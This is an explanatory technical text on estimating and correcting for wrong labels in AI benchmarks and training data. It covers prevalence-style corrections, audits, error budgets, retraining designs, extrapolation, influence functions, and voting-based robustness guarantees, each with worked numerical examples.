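Rogan and Gladen published the two-class version for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It works like the earlier correction for checkers who make mistakes. If sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, then

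share who are ill = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This formula applies to a benchmark if a right answer stands for the illness and being marked correct stands for the positive test. In the example, right answers are marked correct 95% of the time and wrong answers are marked wrong 98.3% of the time, so the formula again gives 94.6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language models that grade answers.

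The corrected result is only as precise as the error rates used to compute it. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The formula lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In the benchmark example, each extra point of noise raises the corrected score by about one point, so noise rates of 3.1% and 7.6% give corrected scores of 92.8% and 97.3%.

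Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. At a noise rate of 11%, the model's true score would be 101%, because its measured score of 90% is above the ceiling of 89%. Edwards and colleagues point out that impossible values show that the error rates don't fit the data. For a benchmark, an impossible value can also mean that the model shares the labelers' mistakes.

Suppose the model learned the labelers' habits, so that on the mislabeled questions it matches the wrong label 60% of the time and gives the correct answer only 30% of the time. Its true score is 90 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.60), or 88.5%. The formula still gives 94.6%, so it raises the measured 90%, which was already too high.

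The skin cancer study by Hekler and colleagues shows how large this mistake can be. The task had two classes, and the dermatologists' labels were wrong on 35% of the test images.

| Network trained on | Score against dermatologists' labels | Formula's estimate | Score against biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' labels | 75.0% | 133% | 64.2% |
| Biopsies | 64.5% | 98% | 73.8% |

The formula also still ranks the worse network first. It applies one noise rate to every model, which multiplies every difference between their scores by the same factor, so it can't correct a ranking that wrong labels have reversed.

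Using separate error rates for each model avoids this problem but requires checking each model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the shortcut of using one set of rates for two models. Fiedler measured a grader's quality by J, the denominator of Rogan and Gladen's formula. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one AI grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. With shared rates, the formula ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

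The resulting error grows with 1/J, so it is much larger for a poor grader than for a good answer key. In the benchmark example, J is 0.93, so the error is barely amplified. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between these values, since models with very different values shouldn't share a correction.

### Correcting with an audited sample

The experts' 400 rechecked labels can do more than estimate the noise rate. Suppose the model answered 19 of the 20 mislabeled questions correctly and matched the wrong label on the other. With the right labels, it gains 19 marks and loses one, a net gain of 18 in 400, or 4.5 points. The corrected score is therefore 94.5%:

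corrected score = recorded score + average of (true mark − recorded mark) in the audit.

This correction works regardless of how label errors and model errors are related. If the model had matched most of the wrong labels, its audit score and corrected score would both have been lower.

If d is the share of marks that change, c the average change and n the number of questions audited, the standard error is

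√[(d − c²) / n] = √[(0.05 − 0.045²) / 400] = 1.1 points.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 92.4% to 96.6%. The estimate from the formula in the previous section also has a standard error of about 1.1 points when the noise rate comes from this audit. The formula therefore adds an assumption without adding precision, and is useful mainly when someone has published a score and a noise rate but not the model's answers.

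One audit of the labels can be used for every model, including models released later, because a corrected label applies to any model's answer. Fiedler notes that when the problem is instead an unreliable grader, this kind of correction generally needs new human verdicts on each model's answers.

The audit can't correct errors that the experts miss. If they caught only two thirds of the wrong labels, the correction would be about 3 points instead of 4.5.

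**Prediction-powered inference.** This correction is a simple case of a general method that combines a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the method on several real tasks. In every task, the interval that treated a model's predictions as correct missed the true value. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies a version with an adjustable weight λ to AI evaluation. For a benchmark, it becomes

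true score in the audit + λ × (recorded score on the other questions − recorded score in the audit).

The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, even if the recorded marks are biased. Setting λ to 1 gives almost the same estimate as the simple correction, while setting it to 0 gives the model's score on only the 400 checked questions, without using the old labels.

In the example, both choices have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so at λ = 1 the other 9,600 questions add almost no precision. Because the model's real mistakes are about as rare as the wrong labels, an answer marked wrong is only weak evidence of a real mistake. A weight of about 0.5 makes better use of the old labels and lowers the standard error to 0.8 points.

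*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning an audit. If the unaudited measurements explain a share R² of the variation in the true ones, using them reduces the number of audited measurements needed by about that share. In the example, R² is 47%, so about 210 audited questions, combined with well-weighted unaudited measurements, are as informative as 400 audited questions alone. The rule is less reliable with fewer than 20 audited items.

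**Which questions to audit.** The experts can do better still by checking 200 of the 1,000 questions on which the model lost a mark and 200 of the 9,000 on which it earned one. Suppose the model was actually right on 95 of the first group and 199 of the second. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.10 × 95/200 + 0.90 × 199/200 = 94.3%,

with a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is roughly half the standard error of the simple audit for the same work, though it is only approximate because the second group contains a single error.

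The second group is necessary even though almost every label in it is right, because an audit of only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, similarly warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that it knows of no valid way to estimate a new test's accuracy by rechecking only the patients on whom the new test and an imperfect older one disagree.

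If earlier results influence which question the experts check next, the usual theory does not directly apply. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals for such audits.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of labels that would have to be wrong to overturn a conclusion. Suppose one model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and another scores 87%, a gap of 300 marks. Correcting one wrong label can change the gap by at most 2 marks, so at least 150 labels would have to be wrong to produce a tie. With an estimated 500 wrong labels, a reversal is possible in principle.

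The models' answers show where those 150 labels would have to be.

| Recorded marks | Questions | How a corrected label could affect the leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader earns a mark | 700 | Lower it by up to 2 marks |
| Neither earns a mark, and their answers differ | 100 | Lower it by up to 1 mark |
| Only the rival earns a mark | 400 | Never lower it |
| Both give the same answer | 8,800 | No effect |

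Errors in the first row alone would produce a tie only if about 21% of those 700 labels were wrong and the rival's answer was correct each time. Suppose experts check 100 of the 700 at random and find three wrong labels. The noise rate among the 700 is then at most 8.5% with 95% confidence, or about 60 labels. Those errors could reduce the leader's advantage by 120 marks, and errors in the second row could reduce it by another 100. The leader would still be 80 marks ahead. Checking 100 labels from the right group can therefore settle a comparison that the overall noise rate leaves undecided.

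In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) applied an error budget to a survey of 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks. A language model read each paper and labeled features of its design, such as whether an AI grades the answers. Wang compared the first eight months of 2024 with the same months of 2026, then calculated how far each trend could shift if up to 5% of the labels in each period were wrong in the direction that weakens the trend. The last column below is half the observed change, because errors in both periods can work against the trend.

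| Share of papers with this feature | Observed change | Range with 5% of labels wrong | Error rate that could erase the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests agents | +19.3 points | +9.3 to +29.3 | 9.6% |
| An AI grades answers | +14.5 points | +4.5 to +24.5 | 7.3% |
| Running a program or checking an environment grades answers | +11.6 points | +1.6 to +21.5 | 5.8% |
| English only | +3.0 points | −6.9 to +13.0 | 1.5% |
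| Includes AI-generated material | +1.8 points | −8.2 to +11.8 | 0.9% |

Only the large trends hold under the 5% budget. Changes in subject matter are less robust, and even with a 3% budget, only two of the 13 subject categories are certain to have changed in the observed direction.

Wang calls these budgets hypothetical. A manual check of 100 included papers confirmed that 99 belonged in the survey, but it didn't measure how often the recorded features were wrong. We can therefore rely on the large trends only if the real error rate is below the value in the last column. But a small trend that fails the test may still be real, because most of the errors cancel out if the language model makes the same kind of mistake equally often in both periods.

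A quicker check is to drop the suspicious questions and see whether the conclusion changes. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) did this when comparing two ways to get an answer from a model whose reasoning is cut short. Removing 140 flagged questions raised one method's average advantage from 4.1 to 4.4 points, so the flagged questions didn't create the advantage. The check can't detect the effect of wrong labels that nobody flagged.

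### Removing or repairing

If experts find every wrong label in the example, removing the mislabeled questions and correcting their labels both give a score of about 94.5%, because the model is about as accurate on those questions as on the rest. When models differ mainly on the mislabeled questions, removing them hides the difference.

In the word-sense test of Philippov and colleagues, dropping mislabelled items instead of repairing them would have narrowed the gap between GPT-5.5 and the older system ConSeC. Lexicographers changed the labels of 211 items in the last round. GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5 from these changes, whereas ConSeC had matched many of the old labels. Without the 211 items, GPT-5.5's score would have stayed close to 95.6%, but ConSeC's would have risen from 84.9% to about 86%.

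Many faulty questions can't be repaired because they have no right answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one of several models got wrong. On the 14 benchmarks with full counts, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and relabeled only 26. One removed question says a farm has ten stalls and later refers to twenty. These counts are minimums, as in any audit that checks only the questions models get wrong.

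Rewriting questions can also create new faults, so a repaired test needs to be audited again. Balepur and colleagues found that GoldenSwag, a revision of the HellaSwag benchmark, cut the share of questions with several right answers from 18% to 4% but raised the share with mismatched grammar from 68% to 79%. When they asked three language models to fix badly written questions, 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

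If developers remove every question on which some models reject the answer key, they also remove questions those models got wrong. Suppose models A and B both have a recorded score of 90%, and the developers drop 550 questions because A and several similar models reject the key. The key is wrong on 400 of these, which both A and B answered correctly. On the other 150, the key is right, and A and the similar models made the same mistake. B, which comes from a different model family, answered 130 of these correctly.

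| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| After removing all 550 questions | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| After repairing the 400 wrong labels and keeping the rest | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Removing the flagged questions gives A a lead of 1.4 points because it deletes questions that A got wrong and B got right. Having people check the flags before acting on them prevents this, provided they don't simply defer to the models.

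Flagging suspected label errors with models other than the ones being tested reduces the bias but may not eliminate it. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) cleaned ImageNet with the models ranked third and fourth, then tested a combination of the top two, which scored 96.3%. According to the paper, this keeps the accuracy measurement independent. That is true only if the two pairs make different mistakes, and similar models often make the same ones. Some of the 96.3% may therefore come from deleting hard but correctly labeled pictures.

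Balepur and colleagues' pool of possible judges included all ten models they ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that agreed best with people about writing flaws in these benchmarks, rose to first place after the removal. The judges looked for bad writing instead of answering the questions, so any favoritism would be less direct, but Balepur and colleagues don't test for it.

Removing questions can also change what a benchmark measures. If Degtiarev and colleagues had deleted the 134 questions on which all their models rejected the answer key, they would have lost 13% of the questions about perceiving images but only about 6% of those about mathematics and reasoning.

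*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, offers a partial safeguard against label errors. Experts reviewed the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest of 21 models got right and 20 that every model got right. After the review, the benchmark dropped two questions and withheld 19 for revision, leaving 359 of the original 380. Reviewing both extremes can expose errors that raise scores as well as errors that lower them, but it doesn't estimate the noise rate among the questions in between.

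### What a published score should report

The FDA's advice on diagnostic tests applies well to benchmarks. The agency asks for results as fractions as well as percentages, with 95% intervals, and for an account of every case left out. For unclear results, it suggests calculating the score twice, once with all of them counted as positive and once with all of them counted as negative. For a benchmark, that means counting every answer to an unresolved question first as right and then as wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, where 689 of 2,500 questions remain uncertain, the two scores would be almost 28 percentage points apart.

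A reader needs the following to judge a score:

- the recorded score on the original key, the number of questions and the version of the key;
- how many labels the auditors checked, how they chose them, what they counted as an error and how many they found;
- the corrected score with its interval, and the assumption behind the correction;
- the number of questions removed, repaired or left unresolved, with every model's score before and after;
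- which models helped to flag or repair questions, and whether they or their relatives appear in the ranking;
- for a claim that one model is better, the number of wrong labels that would overturn it.

For the example, most of this fits in a few lines: "The model scored 9,000/10,000 (90.0%) on version 1 of the key. Experts rechecked 400 random labels and found 20 wrong (5.0%, 95% interval 3.1% to 7.6%). The corrected score is 94.5% (92.4% to 96.6%), assuming the experts' verdicts are right. We removed no questions, and we used no AI model in the audit."

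## How can the effect of wrong training labels on a result be measured or bounded?

The most direct way to measure the effect of wrong training labels is to correct them, retrain the model several times on both the original and corrected labels, and compare the scores. Developers who can't correct the labels can add more errors and use the resulting drop in scores to estimate the effect of the existing ones, or they can estimate each label's influence on the model. A voting method can guarantee that a small number of wrong labels did not change an answer, but the guarantee often covers fewer errors than a cleaned dataset still contains, and the method lowers accuracy.

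The effect of wrong training labels is the difference between the existing model and the one that correct labels would have produced. Measuring this difference generally requires training the second model. Wrong test labels are easier to study, because correcting them only requires rescoring the same answers. Even two training runs on identical data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random.

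*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides the error in predicting a retrained model's behavior into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the average over many retrained models, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variation of individual runs around that average, which is unrelated to the data. Measuring the average effect of wrong labels therefore takes many runs. To measure their effect on one particular model, developers can fix every random choice and change only the labels, but the result may not hold for another run.

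### Repair and retrain

In a paired design, developers train n models on the original labels and n on the repaired ones, with the same settings. The two models in each pair share a seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The developers score every model against corrected test labels and average the score difference across the n pairs.

If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and the two runs in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the average difference has a standard error of

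σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 (1 − ρ) σ²/δ².

The table assumes that runs vary by one point (σ = 1).

| True effect | Runs per version if pairing does not help (ρ = 0) | Runs per version if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 points | 63 | 31 |
| 0.3 points | 174 | 87 |

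Detecting a one-point effect therefore takes about 32 training runs in total, or 16 if pairing works well. Developers must also estimate σ from the same runs, so the exact requirement is slightly higher, at 17 runs per version without pairing and 10 with it. The effect in the bottom row is roughly the loss estimated earlier for 2% random errors, so measuring a loss that small directly is rarely practical.

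Pairing may help less than developers hope. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines aren't smooth, meaning a tiny change in the weight of one example can change the final model unpredictably. The two runs in a pair then diverge despite the shared seed, and ρ falls toward zero. Developers can roughly estimate ρ from the first few pairs before running the rest.

A few runs are enough if the effect is much larger than the variation between runs. In the five-against-five comparison by Song and colleagues, the two groups' scores on the reversed test pairs did not overlap. Of the 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, only two separate the scores completely, so chance alone would produce this result 0.8% of the time. With three runs per version, complete separation would happen by chance 10% of the time.

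More training runs reduce only the variation between models. The sampling error of the test set stays the same, so a small test set can still hide the effect.

The comparison also measures only the effect of the errors that the developers repaired. If the repair lowers the noise rate from 5% to 1%, the gain reflects the four percentage points removed. The remaining 1% may consist of errors that are harder to find and do a different amount of harm. If the developers delete suspicious examples instead of correcting them, they need a third version of the training set with the same number of examples removed at random, because losing data can also change the score.

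### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Developers who can't correct the training labels can still estimate the effect of the errors by deliberately adding more. *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models* (Cook and Stefanski, 1994) introduced this approach for measurements with a known amount of error. The method adds further error in known steps, recalculates the result at each step, and extends the trend back to zero error. *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression* (Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre, 2006) adapted it to wrongly recorded classes.

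Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the labels in a ten-class training set are wrong. To raise the error rate to 10%, the developers change a random 5.3% of the labels. They need slightly more than 5% because some of the changes fall on labels that were already wrong. To reach 20%, they change 15.9%. They then train models at each error rate and score them on correct test labels.

| Total noise in the training labels | Accuracy |
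|---|---|
| 5% (labels as they stand) | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 86.0% |
| 0%, from the best-fitting straight line | 91.5% |
| 0%, from a quadratic curve | 90.7% |

The quadratic curve through the three points gives

accuracy at zero noise = (8/3) × 90.0 − 2 × 89.0 + (1/3) × 86.0 = 90.7%.

The residual errors therefore lower accuracy by an estimated 0.7 points with the curve and 1.5 points with the line. The line misses each measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, so the data hardly help to choose between the two.

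Extrapolation also magnifies chance variation. If runs vary by one point and the developers train one model at each noise level, the estimate at zero noise has a standard error of 1.2 points with the line and 3.3 with the curve. Reducing the curve's standard error to half a point would take 45 runs at each level, so the method avoids relabeling but can require much more training.

In *Simulation-Extrapolation*, Stefanski and Cook (1993) suggest adding at most about twice the error already present, which here would mean stopping near a total of 15%. They found that a quadratic curve tends to correct too little in regression problems because the true curve bends most sharply near zero error. A wider range of added error makes this worse. Khan and Misri's results suggest that a language model's curve may flatten near zero, in which case a straight line would overstate the harm.

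Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006) tested the method on simulated data in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*. They estimated how strongly one yes-or-no variable affected another when 20% of the recorded outcomes were wrong. The true strength was 1, and ignoring the errors gave an estimate of 0.57. Extrapolation removed most of this bias, raising the estimate to 0.90 with a quadratic curve and 0.97 with an exponential one, but it also increased the standard error from 0.13 to 0.23 and 0.27 respectively. These results are for a simple statistical model, and for neural networks the method is only a reasonable approximation.

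The method assumes that the added errors resemble the residual ones. If the residual errors confuse similar classes and the developers add random errors, which tend to do less damage, they will probably underestimate the harm. Developers can do better by auditing labels to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, then adding errors in the same proportions.

Even that table can't reproduce errors that depend on the individual example. If labelers mostly mislabel blurry wolves, changing the labels of randomly chosen wolves spreads the errors over clear pictures, where many correct labels outweigh them, so the extrapolated loss would be too small. A wrong estimate of the starting noise rate also shifts the result, because that rate determines how far back the trend is extrapolated.

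### Estimating each label's influence

Influence functions estimate how a model would change without a given training example, without retraining it. They give each example a weight and calculate how a small change in that weight would affect some measurement f, such as the model's loss on a test question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) writes the effect of removing example i from a set of N as

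change in f ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ describes how the example's loss changes with the model's weights, and q describes how f changes with them. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far removing one example moves the weights. To estimate the effect of correcting a label, one can replace gᵢ with the difference between its values for the wrong and right labels. The sum of these estimates over all suspicious labels gives their total effect if the individual effects are independent. The measurement must change smoothly with the weights, so these methods usually estimate a change in loss instead of accuracy.

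The approximation is very good for simple models such as logistic regression. Neural networks violate its assumptions, because developers rarely train them until the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature of the loss is often zero or negative in some directions. The usual adjustments make the formula computable, but it then estimates something closer to how the existing model would change if someone made it forget one example while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly the same.

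Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence-function estimates performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in a model's weights doesn't always change its behavior.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid approximating H by working backward through every step of the training run, which gives the exact effect of a small change in each example's weight. They used this to predict the losses of models retrained without a random 1% of the data. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while older methods did no better than guessing.

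Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the difference in *Bergson*, using 400 retrained versions of GPT-2.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few points along the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed data | 0.18 |

The bottom three methods are too inaccurate to measure how a set of wrong labels changed a score, but they can help find examples worth checking. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact. They then looked at which sentences the influence methods ranked highest for answers that depended on the removed material. At best, 30% to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern,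 depending on which pattern was tested. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, but for reflexives such as "himself", a plain word search found the right sentences every time.

MAGIC is accurate enough to measure an effect, at least in small models. One calculation takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single calculation can cover a whole benchmark, because the average loss over all its questions counts as one measurement. Quirke and colleagues applied this to a model with 7 billion weights and a test of biosecurity knowledge. When they removed the 10% of training tokens with the highest estimated influence and retrained the model, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

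MAGIC needs a smooth training run that the user controls, so it can't assess a downloaded model whose training nobody can repeat. It also becomes less accurate as more of the data changes, and the decline is noticeable by the time 20% is missing. Ilyas and Engstrom removed examples at random, but wrong labels may all shift the result in the same direction, so a test with a realistic group of errors would be better evidence.

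It takes less work to check whether the model has learned the wrong labels at all. Song and colleagues tracked their training pairs through a full pass over the data. By the end, the model favored the recorded reply on about 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of confirmed errors. At an early stage, when the loss was nearly the same for both groups, training was already moving the model away from the recorded reply on 57% of the errors and 37% of the clean pairs. So the model had not learned most of these errors, though that doesn't show how much the score would rise without them.

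### How few examples could overturn a finding

Developers may only need to know whether the wrong labels could reverse a conclusion. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proposed measuring this by the smallest share of the data whose removal would overturn the finding. Testing every possible set of points to remove is impractical. With 400 data points, there are about a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

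One method estimates the effect of removing each point separately, sorts the points by that effect, and adds up the largest effects until the total is enough to change the conclusion. For example, suppose one training method leads another by 0.6 points, and each of the 30 most helpful examples contributes 0.02 points to that lead. Removing those 30 examples, or 0.3% of a set of 10,000, would erase the lead.

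Rerunning the analysis without the chosen points then checks the result. If the conclusion changes, the finding is certainly that fragile. If it doesn't, a different small set might still overturn it, because the sorting is approximate. Broderick and colleagues found that a single observation out of 16,500 in a study of small loans in Mexico determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Other findings held even after removing 5% or 10% of the data. Fragility depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, and it doesn't disappear in larger samples.

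Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to rankings of language models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two replies, fits a score for each model to the votes. Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two in a set of 50,000, changed which model ranked first, and refitting the scores confirmed the change. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written questions, were much more stable.

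These figures describe the worst case, and the noise rate alone isn't enough to tell how likely that case is. If 1.6% of the 10,000 examples above are mislabeled at random, the 30 critical ones contain about half an error on average, so the lead is probably safe. The useful next step is to check those 30 labels by hand. The measure can also understate the danger, because a wrong label does more than remove a right one. For example, a vote recorded for the wrong model takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so about half as many wrong votes as missing votes could overturn a close ranking.

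For neural networks, the list of critical examples is only as reliable as the influence estimates used to make it. Retraining can still confirm that a particular set matters, if there are enough runs to rule out chance.

### Guarantees from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method that guarantees a limit on the effect of a changed label. The method divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and outputs the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part, and the assignment doesn't depend on the other examples. If it doesn't depend on the label either, changing a label affects only one part and so changes at most one vote.

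Suppose a company divides 10,000 photographs into 100 parts of 100. For one new picture, 70 models vote "wolf", 20 vote "husky", and ten vote for other animals. Each changed label can move at most one vote from "wolf" to "husky", which narrows the lead by two. In general,

changed labels the answer withstands = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

rounded down. Here that is 50/2 = 25 labels, or 0.25% of the training set. At exactly 25 changes the vote could be tied at 45, so the guarantee falls to 24 if the rule for breaking ties favors "husky".

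The guarantee holds for any pattern of errors. If at most 25 of the labels are wrong, a vote among models trained on the correct labels would have given the same answer. Training must be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the seed for each part.

If the assignment rule uses the label as well as the photograph, correcting a label can move the photograph to another part. Two votes may then change, so the guarantee drops to 12 labels.

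The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In one version, each model trained only on its own part of the data. In the other, the models shared features learned from all the images without their labels, and only the final step used each part's labels. The last column gives the number of wrong labels at which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

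| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, shared features | Wrong labels withstood, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 90.9% | 25 (0.05%) |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 90.3% | 124 (0.25%) |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | 89.0% | 392 (0.78%) |

As the parts get smaller, accuracy falls sharply with separate models but by less than two points with shared features, while the guarantee in the shared-feature case becomes about 16 times as large. Fine-tuning a pretrained model resembles the shared-feature case, since the model already has useful features and may need few labels, but these experiments cover only images.

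When the training set is split into k parts, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if more than k/2 labels were changed. To cover the 160 errors that remain in the company's photographs, the method would need at least 320 parts with about 31 photographs each, and nearly all of the models would have to agree.

The share of test answers that are both right and guaranteed is a lower limit on the score that the voting models would have reached with correct training labels. This limit is conservative because it allows a different worst-case set of errors for every test question, whereas a real dataset contains only one set. It also applies only to the voting models, so it guarantees nothing about a single model that a company trains on all 10,000 photographs.

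Later methods divide the data differently. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging, which trains models on random, overlapping subsets and gives guarantees that hold with high probability rather than with certainty. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate answer requires n correct examples, a training set of N can withstand only a number of altered examples roughly proportional to N/n. If this is right, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.
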